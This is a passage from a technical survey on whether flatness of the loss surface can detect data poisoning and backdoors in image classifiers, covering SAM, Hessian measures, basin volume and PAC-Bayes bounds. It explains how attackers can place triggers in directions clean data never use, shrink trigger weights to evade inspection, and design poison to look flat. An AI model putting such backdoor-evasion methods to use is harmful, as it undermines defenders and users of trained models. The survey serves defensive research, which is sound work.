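Baek and colleagues argue that the flatness of the final minimum can't explain the peak, because the peak comes long before training converges. They looked for the cause in the gradient's two factors, the output error and the output derivatives. In a linear classifier the derivatives are fixed, so SAM can act only through the output error. Suppose SAM's uphill move shifts every score by 1 away from the example's label. For a correctly labeled example with a score of 3 on the label's side, the output error rises from 0.047 to 0.119, so the example counts 2.5 times as much in the gradient. For a mislabeled example with a score of 3 on the other side, the error rises only from 0.953 to 0.982. The correctly labeled examples therefore keep their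 influence for longer.

In deep networks this reweighting mattered little. When Baek and colleagues used the uphill point only for the output error, accuracy was 54.1%, barely above ordinary training. When they used it only for the output derivatives, essentially the same combination as in Functional-SAM, accuracy was 69.2%, almost the full gain. They show that in a two-layer linear network this version acts roughly like a penalty on the size of the hidden activations and the last layer's weights. Adding such a penalty to ordinary training of the ResNet-18 raised accuracy to 60.8%, about half the gain. With no wrong labels, the penalty improved accuracy by only 1 point, while SAM improved it by 8, so SAM's benefit on clean data must also have another source.

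Luong and colleagues compared SAM's gradient with the ordinary gradient weight by weight. In a given update, SAM's gradient was smaller for 35% to 45% of the weights, and for those weights the ordinary gradient increasingly resembled the gradient from the mislabeled examples alone. When they restored the ordinary gradient for those weights, the network memorized nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under SAM, while its accuracy on the correctly labeled examples stayed about the same. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, shrinking SAM's gradient further for those weights raised test accuracy from 61.2% to 66.3% without extra computation.

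This is good evidence that SAM slows memorization, but it doesn't show that SAM makes a poisoned minimum as flat as a clean one. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that adding mislabeled examples to a training set led to minima with smaller basins on the original, clean examples. They trained mainly with AdamW but report similar results with SAM.

### Training on a backdoored set

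Networks have difficulty learning random wrong labels because the labels follow no pattern and have to be memorized one by one. In a backdoor attack, the trigger always appears with the attacker's label, so the network learns the association easily, and there is little reason to expect SAM to slow that learning.

Few experiments have trained with SAM on deliberately poisoned data. The most direct evidence comes from *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which uses SAM to make backdoors stronger. In the paper, a defender wants to find the poisoned images in a suspicious training set. Many detection methods train a network on the whole set and look for images that it processes unusually, but these methods work badly if the backdoor is weak.

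Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten different attacks, usually poisoning 5% of the images, and measured how much each unit's activation changed when they added the trigger to a clean image. Compared with ordinary training, SAM increased this change in the units that already responded most and sometimes reduced it in the others. The strongly responding units also had larger weights. They also prove that, in a two-layer network, a SAM update on a poisoned example raises the input to such units more than an ordinary update does, if the weights leading out of those units meet a certain condition.

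The table gives detection rates for the Blended attack, which mixes a faint trigger picture into the whole image. The rates in the SAM columns also reflect a rescaling of the network's features.

| Detection method | Poisoned images found, ordinary | Poisoned images found, SAM | Clean images flagged, ordinary | Clean images flagged, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | 29.9% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
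| SCAn | 99.2% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spectral Signature | 32.9% | 94.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 2.3% | 98.8% | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| Beatrix | 5.0% | 99.8% | 5.0% | 1.5% |

Across ten attacks and five methods, the share of poisoned images found rose by an average of 34 percentage points. Most of the gain seems to come from SAM itself. With Spectral Signature on the Blended attack, SAM alone raised the share from 32.9% to 90.6%, while the rescaling alone raised it to 60.4%. The method can also cause many more clean images to be flagged. On the BadNets attack, Activation Clustering without SAM found 96.8% of the poisoned images and flagged almost no clean ones. With SAM, it flagged 13.3% of the clean images, throwing out about 6,300 of them along with fewer than 2,400 poisoned ones.

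These experiments show a stronger internal response to the trigger, which doesn't necessarily mean a higher attack success rate. The effect makes sense, though, because to keep the poisoned training loss low throughout a neighborhood of the weights, the network must keep giving triggered images the attacker's label when the weights move, and a stronger response to the trigger helps it do so. In earlier work, some of the same researchers used SAM to fine-tune backdoored networks on clean images, and the weights of the trigger-sensitive units shrank instead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the poison in their own training data.

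An attacker who controls the training can also use SAM. In Foret and colleagues' experiment, the training method alone changed the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 24, so a backdoored network trained with SAM might well look flatter than a clean network trained without it. An attacker who controls only the data can also aim for flatness. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) designs poison to reduce the sharpness of the attacker's loss. Its plots show a smoother loss surface than an earlier backdoor attack produced, for a ResNet-18 with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned.

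## What can curvature on clean data reveal in principle?

Among networks that fit the clean data perfectly, a poisoned one can be flatter than a good one, sharper, or equally sharp. A model with two weights can produce all three cases, and a small change to it creates a backdoor that no measurement of the clean loss can detect. Flatness can still help guarantee low error on clean inputs if the attacker only adds training examples and the weights end up close to a point fixed in advance.

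### Three solutions for one clean example

For example, a linear model might predict β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ from two inputs. The true weights are β = (1, 0), so the correct output is always x₁. The clean sample is a single example, x = (1, 0.1) with y = 1.

An attacker adds one example, x = (0, 1), with the label 5. Fitting it requires β₂ = 5. Fitting the clean example too requires β₁ + 0.1 × 5 = 1, so β₁ = 0.5. If the label is −5 instead, the same steps give β₂ = −5 and β₁ = 1.5. By choosing the label, the attacker can reach any weights on the line β₁ = 1 − 0.1β₂. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) studies attackers who first pick the weights they want and then look for examples that lead training there.

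All three solutions fit the clean example exactly. At x = (1, 1), where the right answer is 1, they predict 1, 5.5 and −3.5.

Measured as half the squared error, the clean loss is ½(β₁ + 0.1β₂ − 1)². Its Hessian has 1 and 0.01 on the diagonal and 0.1 in both other entries. These entries don't depend on β, so the Hessian is the same at all three solutions. Its trace is 1.01, and its largest eigenvalue is also 1.01 because the other eigenvalue is zero.

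Now write each weight as a product, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. This gives a simple two-layer network, which Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, use as a model of larger ones. It can compute exactly the same functions as before. The output changes at rate xᵢvᵢ as uᵢ moves and at rate xᵢuᵢ as vᵢ moves. At an exact fit, the trace is the sum of the squares of these rates:

trace = x₁²(u₁² + v₁²) + x₂²(u₂² + v₂²).

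For a given function, the trace is lowest when the weights are balanced, with |uᵢ| = |vᵢ|. Then uᵢ² and vᵢ² both equal |βᵢ|, and the trace on the clean example is 2(|β₁| + 0.01|β₂|). This is 2 for the true weights, 1.1 for the weights that fit the poison labeled 5, and 3.1 for those that fit the poison labeled −5.

| Quantity | True weights (1, 0) | Poison labeled 5: (0.5, 5) | Poison labeled −5: (1.5, −5) |
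|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the clean input (1, 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction at (1, 1) | 1 | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| Trace, linear model | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Trace, product model | 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Adaptive sharpness divided by ρ², product model | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Relative flatness of each layer, product model | 1 | 3.0 | 10.1 |
| Squared length of all weights, product model | 2 | 11 | 13 |

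The label 5 makes the network flatter because β₂ replaces β₁ as the source of about half the prediction on the clean example, and a weight on such a small input adds little curvature. The label −5 makes the network sharper because β₁ has to grow to cancel the effect of β₂. The flattest exact fit to the clean example is β = (0, 10), with a trace of 0.2, but it predicts 10 at (1, 1), which is a worse answer than either poisoned solution in the table gives.

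Since all the networks have balanced layers, rescaling can't explain these differences, and adaptive sharpness ranks the solutions in the same order as the trace. Relative flatness does put both poisoned solutions above the true one, because it also multiplies by the squared length of the weights, but this works only because the true weights happen to be small. If the truth were (0.5, 5), (1, 0) would be a wrong solution, yet every number in the table would stay the same. All three solutions fit the clean example equally well, so choosing between them requires an assumption about what true functions look like.

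### When clean data cover every direction

The attack in this example uses a direction that the clean data barely cover. The input x₂ = 0.1 is squared in the trace, so a weight of 5 on it adds only as much as a weight of 0.05 on the first input. If the two inputs were uncorrelated and had the same scale, the trace would be proportional to |β₁| + |β₂|, and both poisoned solutions would be more than five times as sharp as the true one.

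Andriushchenko and colleagues make this assumption when they analyze the same kind of network. It can't hold exactly if there are fewer examples than input dimensions, because some direction then has no data. In the two-weight model, adding the clean example x = (1, −0.1) with y = 1 would leave (1, 0) as the only exact fit. The attacker then couldn't change the function without raising the clean training loss.

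On clean data, a flatter network of this type can have a higher test loss, depending on how sharpness is measured. Even and colleagues trained the product model on 20 noise-free examples with 30 inputs each, of which only 3 mattered. When they trained with small random batches, larger steps lowered both the trace and the test loss. When they used the full sample in every step, larger steps lowered the largest eigenvalue but raised the test loss.

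There are also problems where the flattest solution is the right one. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) considers networks that multiply several weight matrices to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. Among exact fits, minimizing the trace approximately minimizes the nuclear norm of the product, which is the sum of its singular values and favors matrices of low rank. The paper also cites an earlier proof that with two layers the flattest solution recovers a true matrix of low rank. The nuclear norm result requires measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so that a large one cannot have only a small effect on the measurements. In the example, by contrast, the weight of 5 is large but changes the clean prediction by only 0.5.

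### A trigger that clean data never contain

If the second input is now 0 in all clean data, it can act as a trigger. The attacker again adds (0, 1) with the label 5, and training can fit this point with β = (1, 5) instead of (1, 0). The two networks give the same outputs on every clean input. When the attacker sets x₂ to 1, the backdoored network adds 5 to its output.

The clean loss doesn't depend on β₂, so it has the same value, gradient, Hessian and higher derivatives at both solutions. The same change to the weights also changes the loss equally at both, so worst-case and average-case sharpness agree at every radius. Writing the weights as products makes no difference, because the clean loss doesn't depend on u₂ or v₂ either. More clean examples wouldn't distinguish the solutions.

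Schliserman and colleagues also built their flat but badly generalizing minimum around a weight about which the training data contain no evidence. They prove that, with suitable step sizes and radii, gradient descent on SAM's exact objective can end up at such minima on problems where plain gradient descent does as well as possible. In their construction the training sample lacks the evidence by chance, whereas here no clean sample of any size contains the trigger.

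Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. If the clean inputs leave at least one direction of the input space unused, the attacker can add a fixed vector in that direction, the trigger, to some examples and relabel them. With enough clean and poisoned examples, any classifier that fits them all will, with high probability, have low clean error and give the attacker's label to nearly all inputs with the trigger added. The number of poisoned examples required doesn't grow with the number of clean ones, so their share can be tiny. When the input space has many more dimensions than the clean data use, a random trigger also works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

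Real inputs seldom have a feature that is exactly zero, but the same effect appears when a feature varies only a little. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study two classes of normally distributed inputs, where an attacker adds a trigger to some inputs from one class and flips their labels. For squared loss, they prove that the most damaging trigger of a given strength lies along the direction in which the inputs vary least. They find the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison.

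In their linear model, the attacker's best direction is also the flattest direction of the clean loss, provided that the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the class averages. The Hessian of half the squared loss is the average of xxᵀ over the clean inputs, so the clean loss responds least to weight changes in the direction where the inputs vary least.

One could inspect the weights directly, since β₂ = 5 is visible there. If the only clean example is (1, 0), the backdoor raises relative flatness in the linear model from 1 to 26, entirely because the weight vector is longer. However, the attacker can use a stronger trigger with a smaller weight. With x₂ = 100, a β₂ of only 0.05 adds 5 to the output. Flynn and colleagues show that under squared loss, the weight training puts on the trigger peaks at some trigger strength and then falls roughly in inverse proportion to that strength,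 so the product of the two levels off. Unused weights in a clean network also aren't always zero, because plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values.

A limit on weight size can help a defender who has the training set detect poisoning. Manoj and Blum prove that if there is enough poison and the trigger is no longer than the widest margin the clean data allow, no classifier with weights as small as the clean data permit can fit the whole training set with that margin. Failure to fit the set under this limit would reveal the attack.

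The trigger example rules out a general guarantee, but good and poisoned minima may still differ in curvature in practice. When a deep network learns a trigger, training usually changes weights that clean inputs also use. Those changes can make the clean loss sharper or flatter, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

### A guarantee against added poison

Flatness is more useful against availability poisoning, because the PAC-Bayes bound still applies when an attacker adds training examples. Whether the bound holds depends only on the clean training sample, and when it holds, it covers every distribution Q over the weights at once. It therefore covers a Q centered on whatever weights training reaches, even if the attacker studies the clean sample and adds any examples they like. The prior P must be fixed in advance, and n now counts only the clean examples.

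Some learning guarantees can fail when an attacker adds training examples, even if all the added labels are correct. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker who sees the clean sample before adding such examples. A learner that picks any function fitting all the examples keeps its usual guarantee, however many the attacker adds, because the proof uses an inequality that holds for all candidate functions at once. But a well-known method that is close to optimal on clean data relies on the examples being interchangeable. By doubling the data with correctly labeled examples, the attacker can raise this method's expected error to 1/4, no matter how large the sample is.

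The defender can't compute the clean training loss without knowing which examples are clean, but can limit it. Let ε be the share of poison in the training set and ℓ the average loss over the whole set. If the loss is never negative, the poisoned examples can't lower the total, so ℓ is at least (1 − ε) times the clean average. The clean average is therefore at most ℓ/(1 − ε). Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the same step, except that they count the poison relative to the clean examples. Putting the two parts together, with ℓ averaged over weights drawn from Q, gives

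expected clean test loss ≤ ℓ/(1 − ε) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

The flat minimum in the earlier PAC-Bayes example has a trace of 10 and is a distance of 10 from the prior's center. With noise of σ = 0.1, ℓ is about 0.05. If 5% of the 50,000 training examples are poison, the clean average is at most 0.053. With the remaining 47,500 clean examples, the square root is 0.23, so the expected clean test loss is at most 0.28.

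The bound applies, for example, to a loss of one minus the probability of the correct class. This loss is at least ½ on every mistake, so the randomized network misclassifies at most 56% of clean inputs on average. A poisoned network with a 72% error rate, like the one Huang and colleagues made, would exceed this limit if its error stayed that high under the same noise. It would have to have a sharper training loss or weights farther from the prior's center.

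A limit of 56% is still a poor guarantee. It is worth computing only when there are no fresh clean examples to test the network on.

How much harm an attacker can do also depends on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained after a defender removes outliers, using the true center of each class. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% added poison, and they could certify an upper limit of 7%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which an attacker can exploit like x₂ in the two-weight example.

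### Why the guarantee doesn't contradict the examples

The three-solution example has only one clean training point (n = 1), so the bound is useless there. With more data, the KL term would still separate the solutions. For a prior centered on zero, this term is proportional to the squared length of the weights, which in the product model is 2 for the true solution and 11 for the poisoned one. The poisoned solution is flatter, as measured by the trace, but its KL term is 5.5 times as large.

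If all clean inputs look like (1, 0.1), the poisoned solutions have low clean error, and their failure at (1, 1) doesn't add to it. If some clean inputs look like (1, 1), a large clean sample will probably include a few, and the poisoned solutions won't fit them. When a share q of clean inputs look like (1, 1), the chance that n examples include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 50,000 examples, that chance is negligible if q is one in a thousand, but about 37% if q is one in 50,000. A guarantee about average error doesn't rule out harm on inputs this rare.

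The KL term is also the main reason such bounds are loose. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) finds that tight bounds sometimes require a prior fitted to part of the data. An attacker who has seen the whole clean sample can add poisoned examples to that part, and the prior may then depend on clean examples it should be independent of. To use a fitted prior safely, the defender would need a separate set of trusted data.

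Attackers who replace examples are harder to handle than those who only add them, because the remaining clean examples are no longer a random sample. Suppose the attacker replaces a share η of the training set and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The missing clean examples could have added at most η to the average, so the average loss over the original clean sample is at most ℓ + η, and the bound still holds with this extra term. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) studies this kind of attacker and gives η plus an arbitrarily small amount as the best possible error rate in its setting.

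None of this limits the error on triggered inputs. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyze an attack that adds a trigger to some images of the target class without changing their labels. They prove that if a share α of the target class is poisoned, clean test error is at most (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times the error on the poisoned training set, plus terms that shrink as that set grows. When half of the class is poisoned, the factor is 6.

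They also prove that a low loss on the poisoned training set implies that the backdoor works on new inputs if the trigger is similar across images, misleads a network trained on clean data, and provides a shortcut to the label. Low training loss can therefore guarantee both good clean accuracy and a successful attack.

A guarantee for altered inputs needs assumptions about how they are altered. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) gives one certificate for clean test data and another for test inputs changed by up to a stated amount. Error can be much higher on altered inputs than on clean ones. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) shows that in some problems, an attacker who removes a tiny share of the training examples and also alters test inputs can push the error close to 100%. By the argument above, removing so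 few examples would barely change the guarantee for clean inputs.

### Flatness and inputs far from the clean data

Flatness limits the effect of small changes to an input. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) studies adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. It concludes that flatness gives local robustness, near the inputs where flatness is measured, but not global robustness.

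The argument treats a change in the input as a change in the weights. The last layer multiplies a feature vector φ by a weight matrix W to produce the scores. If altering the input changes φ to φ + ΔAφ, where A is a rotation and Δ is a small number, the scores are the same as if φ had stayed fixed and W had changed to W + ΔWA. A loss that is flat in W therefore changes little when the input is altered this way. If the features change at most L times as fast as the input and have length at least r, then moving the input by a distance s gives a Δ of at most Ls/r.

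For a network with k classes and m features, the resulting limit on the rise in loss is

s²L²κ/(2r²) + s³kmL⁶/(24r³),

where κ is the relative flatness of the last layer at that example. Even if κ is zero, the second term remains, so perfect flatness protects only a limited region. With 10 classes, 512 features, L = r = 1 and a tolerated rise of 0.1, the input can move by at most about 0.08. If L is 10, the distance shrinks to 0.0008.

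These distances are optimistic because the formula leaves out the slope of the loss on the individual example. Opazo's counterexample shows that this slope can be nonzero.

Walter and colleagues then tracked sharpness during attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255 over ten small steps. Sharpness rose, peaked where the predicted class changed, and then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The altered images had reached a flat region where the network was confident but wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley".

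The paper's formula for κ, the same shortcut that Opazo examined, doesn't include the correct label, so high confidence makes κ small whether the answer is right or wrong. Multiplying the last layer's weights by up to 50 made the loss flatter around each image, but the loss rose abruptly beyond a certain distance from the image, and the flat regions were too small to stop attacks from changing the predicted class.

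Qiao and Wang's theorem for networks with a single input has a similar limit. Flatness restricts how much the learned function can bend, but this restriction comes from training inputs where the network is uncertain. It is strongest in the middle of those inputs' range, weakens toward the edges and disappears beyond them.

These results suggest that flatness at clean inputs limits only backdoor triggers that barely change the network's features. A sticker on a road sign can change them much more than that. Measuring curvature at the triggered image may not help either, because a network confident in the attacker's label can be as flat there as a good network is at a clean image.

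## Are networks trained to fail on clean test data sharper?

Networks trained to fail on clean test data are usually sharper than normal ones. In most experiments where researchers made a network fit its clean training data but fail on clean test data, the clean training loss rose faster as the weights moved away from their trained values than it did for a normal network. But training on more correctly labeled data can also make a network look sharp, and on at least one task networks get sharper as they learn to generalize.

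### Adding examples with wrong labels

Ordinary training rarely ends at a minimum that fits the training data and fails badly on test data, so researchers have to force it there. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, divided a data set into a small training set with correct labels and an attack set in which every image had a wrong label. They then minimized

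clean training loss + γ × loss on the attack set,

where γ sets the weight of the attack. A network with enough weights can fit both sets, and what it learns from the attack set ruins its answers on new images. By varying γ and the size of the attack set, they produced networks with very different test accuracies and about 100% training accuracy.

The experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN) kept 512 of the training images, used the rest as the attack set, and trained dozens of networks with 3,781 weights each, few enough to compute the whole Hessian. Its largest eigenvalues were much larger for the failing networks than for the good ones. The experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs used 10,000 clean images and a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights. Its measure of sharpness was the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues),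 estimated from the change in the gradient along 100 random directions. Networks with lower test accuracy again tended to be sharper, but the relationship was loose, and the eigenvalues could hardly distinguish networks that generalized about equally well.

Wu and colleagues also prove an inequality for networks with one hidden layer. If the output changes quickly with the input, then the first-layer weights or the Fisher matrix for the hidden units' biases must be large. When the network fits the data exactly under squared loss, that matrix is proportional to a block of the Hessian, so a jagged function with small weights must be sharp. The inequality doesn't support their conclusion that simple functions lie in flat regions, because it allows a function to be both simple and sharp.

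Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, used the same method on two-class problems, such as telling cars from cats. Their attack sets were never larger than the clean training set. They measured sharpness when training error first reached zero, using the box measure from the large-batch experiments. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), networks with lower test accuracy were sharper overall, with a lot of scatter. The relationship broke down when they trained a small fully connected network with Adam or Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat regions. It held up better for a ResNet-50 trained with Adam. A defender who doesn't know which optimizer produced a network should therefore be wary of judging it by its sharpness.

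Zhang and colleagues also estimated the probability that a network with random weights gives the same outputs as the trained network on all the training and test images. This probability predicted test accuracy well with every optimizer they tried. Rescaling the layers can't change it, because it depends only on the function the network computes. They could only approximate it, using the theory of infinitely wide networks. Calculating it also requires the test images, though not their labels, so it isn't a property of the clean training loss alone.

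### Poison in the starting weights

A network can end at a bad minimum even if its final training run uses only clean data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019), that run starts from poisoned weights. Liu and colleagues made several copies of each training image, blacked out some pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorized these labels, then continued training from the same weights with the original images and correct labels.

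With plain SGD, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but only 56.0% of the test images, compared with 84.8% from an ordinary random start. In the second phase the weights moved about 0.2 times their final length, while from a random start they moved 0.95 times that length. Training seems to have changed the bad network just enough to fit the correct labels.

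Common training techniques largely undo the damage. Momentum alone, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of the previous ones, raised test accuracy to 89.0%, close to the 89.2% from a random start. With momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images together, the network reached 95.3% from either start. An attack that supplies the starting weights would therefore work only if the victim used none of these techniques.

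Liu and colleagues found that the badly started networks had larger weights and that tiny changes to an input more easily made them misclassify it, but they didn't measure curvature. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023), Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues computed exact Hessians after the same kind of start, for networks with around 100,000 weights. On a problem with three classes of points in a plane, ordinary training gave two eigenvalues that stood apart from the rest, and starting from memorized random labels gave more than two.

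Their explanation is that moving the weights along one of these steep directions shifts one section of the decision boundary, which changes the class of nearby points, so a boundary with many sections needs many steep directions. This agrees with the islands and peninsulas that Huang and colleagues saw around the training points of their poisoned network. It may therefore be useful to count the steep directions as well as measure the steepest one.

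Plain SGD stays at such a minimum because nothing pushes it away. Under squared loss, every example's gradient is zero once the network fits the data exactly, so even small random batches add no noise. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove that adding fresh noise to the labels at every step gets the weights moving again. If the loss is smooth enough, training then comes close to a stationary point of

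training loss + (ησ²/B) × R,

where η is the step size, σ the size of the label noise and B the batch size. For small steps, the penalty R is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. The noise therefore drives the network toward flatter solutions, even from a start with zero training loss.

### From width to volume

Huang and colleagues trained the two house-number networks described at the beginning, which scored 97.1% and 28.2% on test images. For the reversed cross-entropy, they used images from a pool of 531,000 that SVHN provides in addition to its training and test sets. The weight β in the poisoned loss was the share of these images in each batch. In plots of the clean training loss around the two networks, the poisoned minimum was much sharper.

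Bad minima were easy to find. On the two-dimensional spiral, Huang and colleagues saved the weights after every tenth pass of ordinary training and started poisoned training from each saved point. Near each of these points, they found a network with nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training still ended at 98.5% test accuracy.

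They think ordinary training misses these minima because their basins occupy so little space. They define the basin as the region around the minimum where the loss stays below 0.1, and estimate its volume as

V = ω_n · E[r(φ)ⁿ].

- n is the number of weights.
- φ is a random direction, and r(φ) is the distance one can move that way before the loss reaches 0.1.
- E is the average over directions, which they estimated from 3,000 of them.
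- ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

On SVHN, the basins of good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones.

That number is so large because of the exponent n. Huang and colleagues give 269,722 weights for the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10, and the SVHN network is presumably about the same size. If one basin is 10% wider than another in every direction, its volume is 1.1^270,000 times as large, or about 11,000 orders of magnitude larger. The reported gap therefore requires the basins to differ in width by only about 9%. For a quadratic loss, a basin 10% wider has about 17% less curvature.

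A small difference in training loss could produce the same gap. With a fixed cutoff of 0.1, a loss of 0.017 has less room to rise than a loss of 0.001. If the curvature is equal, the basin of the network with the higher loss is about 8% narrower, which again changes the volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude. Two networks can differ this much in loss even if both have 100% training accuracy. The plots suggest that curvature does differ here, but the difference in volume alone doesn't prove it.

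The estimate also depends almost entirely on the longest direction in the sample. With 270,000 weights, a direction 1% longer than another contributes more than 10^1,100 times as much to the average.

Rescaling the layers can change the volume too. Fan and colleagues calculate that in a model with two weights, like the one with w₁w₂ = 1, the region reachable in straight lines from a minimum has the same area for every minimum on the curve. They leave open whether this is true in general, but it isn't, because multiplying n₁ weights by α and dividing n₂ others by α multiplies the volume by α^(n₁ − n₂). This changes the volume unless the two groups are the same size.

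In their MNIST network, the first layer has 200,960 weights and biases, and the second has 32,768 weights. Rescaling them with α = 1.1 would change the raw volume by about 7,000 orders of magnitude without changing any predictions. Fan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by filter-normalizing their random directions.

Researchers still disagree about whether volume explains why networks generalize. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many networks with weights of +1 or −1 fit a small training set and reach a given test accuracy. They compared the most common test accuracy among these networks with the accuracy that gradient training reached, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. Gradient training's advantage over a random draw generally shrank as the training set grew. This question matters less for poisoning, because a tiny volume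 makes training unlikely to reach a bad minimum by chance but doesn't stop an attacker from steering it there.

### Measuring volume by behavior

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, replace the loss in this calculation with KL divergence. Their local volume covers the weights one can reach by moving in a straight line from the trained network while keeping the average KL divergence from its original output probabilities within 0.01. The divergence is zero at the trained network, so it starts at the same value for networks with different training losses. The calculation needs inputs but no labels.

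Here, a network's local volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from the Gaussian distribution used for initialization fall in the region around that network. This keeps the volume finite even if some weights have no effect. It also means a network with larger weights can have a smaller local volume at the same curvature, because the Gaussian gives less probability to weights far from its center.

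Scherlis and Belrose show that the simple estimator nearly always gives a volume that is far too small. Suppose a basin has a radius of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the steep axes limit the distance to the basin's edge. In high dimensions, that distance is almost always about 1.4. But the basin has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.2, approximately the geometric mean of 1 and 10. With a million weights, the estimate is too small by roughly 350,000 orders of magnitude. The estimator is still correct on average, but only because of directions so rare that no realistic sample would include one.

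The chance that an estimate exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so when two sampling methods disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly closer. Scherlis and Belrose use this to compare methods that sample flatter directions more often and then correct for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they choose directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training. Someone who receives only the finished weights doesn't have these averages.

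They then poisoned a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10 by the method of Huang and colleagues. With both sampling methods, its local volume on 1,024 held-out images was smaller than an unpoisoned network's. This was also true on the clean part of the training data, where the two networks behave alike. This is the most direct evidence that a measurement on clean training data can reveal poisoning that the network's outputs on that data don't. However, the comparison seems to involve just one pair of networks, and one unusually long direction dominated the simple estimate for the unpoisoned network.

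For much of training, until about step 30,000, the order was the opposite, and the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Scherlis and Belrose attribute this to the poison holding back learning, since the poisoned network's loss was then higher on all three data sets (training, validation and poison). Local volume tends to shrink as a network learns, so a network that has learned less looks flatter. At that stage, comparing volumes alone would have identified the wrong network as poisoned, though the poisoned network could have been recognized by its higher clean training loss.

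Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, but they didn't test this.

### How little poison is enough?

Most of these experiments used a lot of poison. Fan and colleagues also tried small amounts, adding mislabeled images to training sets of 6,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured the basin on the original, correctly labeled images, using a cutoff of 0.1 and 500 random directions. Poison equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to visibly shrink the basin.

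On CIFAR-10, some random seeds gave basins no smaller than normal when there was little poison. Fan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the networks' low test accuracy and to numerical error in the estimates. A real attacker is most likely to manage only a small amount of poison, so the exceptions matter even though they are few.

### More clean data also makes a network look sharp

In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues trained one MNIST network on 60 digits and another on all 60,000, with no poisoned data. They measured both basins using the loss on the 60 digits alone. Both networks fit those digits, but the one trained on 60,000 had a much smaller basin. Its test accuracy was 97.7%, against 67.5% for the other. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. The ranking on MNIST didn't depend on the loss cutoff or on whether basin size was measured by the mean, smallest or largest distance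 to the edge.

Fitting more examples puts more constraints on the weights, whether the labels are right or wrong. A change to the weights that preserves the answers on 60 digits may ruin the answers on thousands of others. Weights that fit those thousands as well may also have less room to change before they get the 60 wrong. A small basin can therefore mean that a network has learned a lot beyond the sample, but it doesn't show whether what the network learned is correct.

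Dataset size can have as large an effect as poison. When Fan and colleagues measured each MNIST network on its own training set, the longest radius was roughly proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training examples. Doubling the data shortens the radius by about 12%. In a network with 235,000 weights, that shrinks the volume by about 13,000 orders of magnitude, more than the minimum gap that Huang and colleagues reported between good and poisoned minima. The comparison is only rough, because the two numbers come from different networks and tasks, and the exponent changes with the cutoff and the scaling of directions.

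Suppose a defender has 1,000 clean examples and receives a network that somebody else trained on 50,000. If the defender trains a reference network on the 1,000 examples, the outside network will probably look sharper even if nobody tampered with it. It may also be the better network. According to Fan and colleagues, poison shrinks the basin more than the same number of correctly labeled examples, but this helps the defender only if they know how much data the outside network was trained on.

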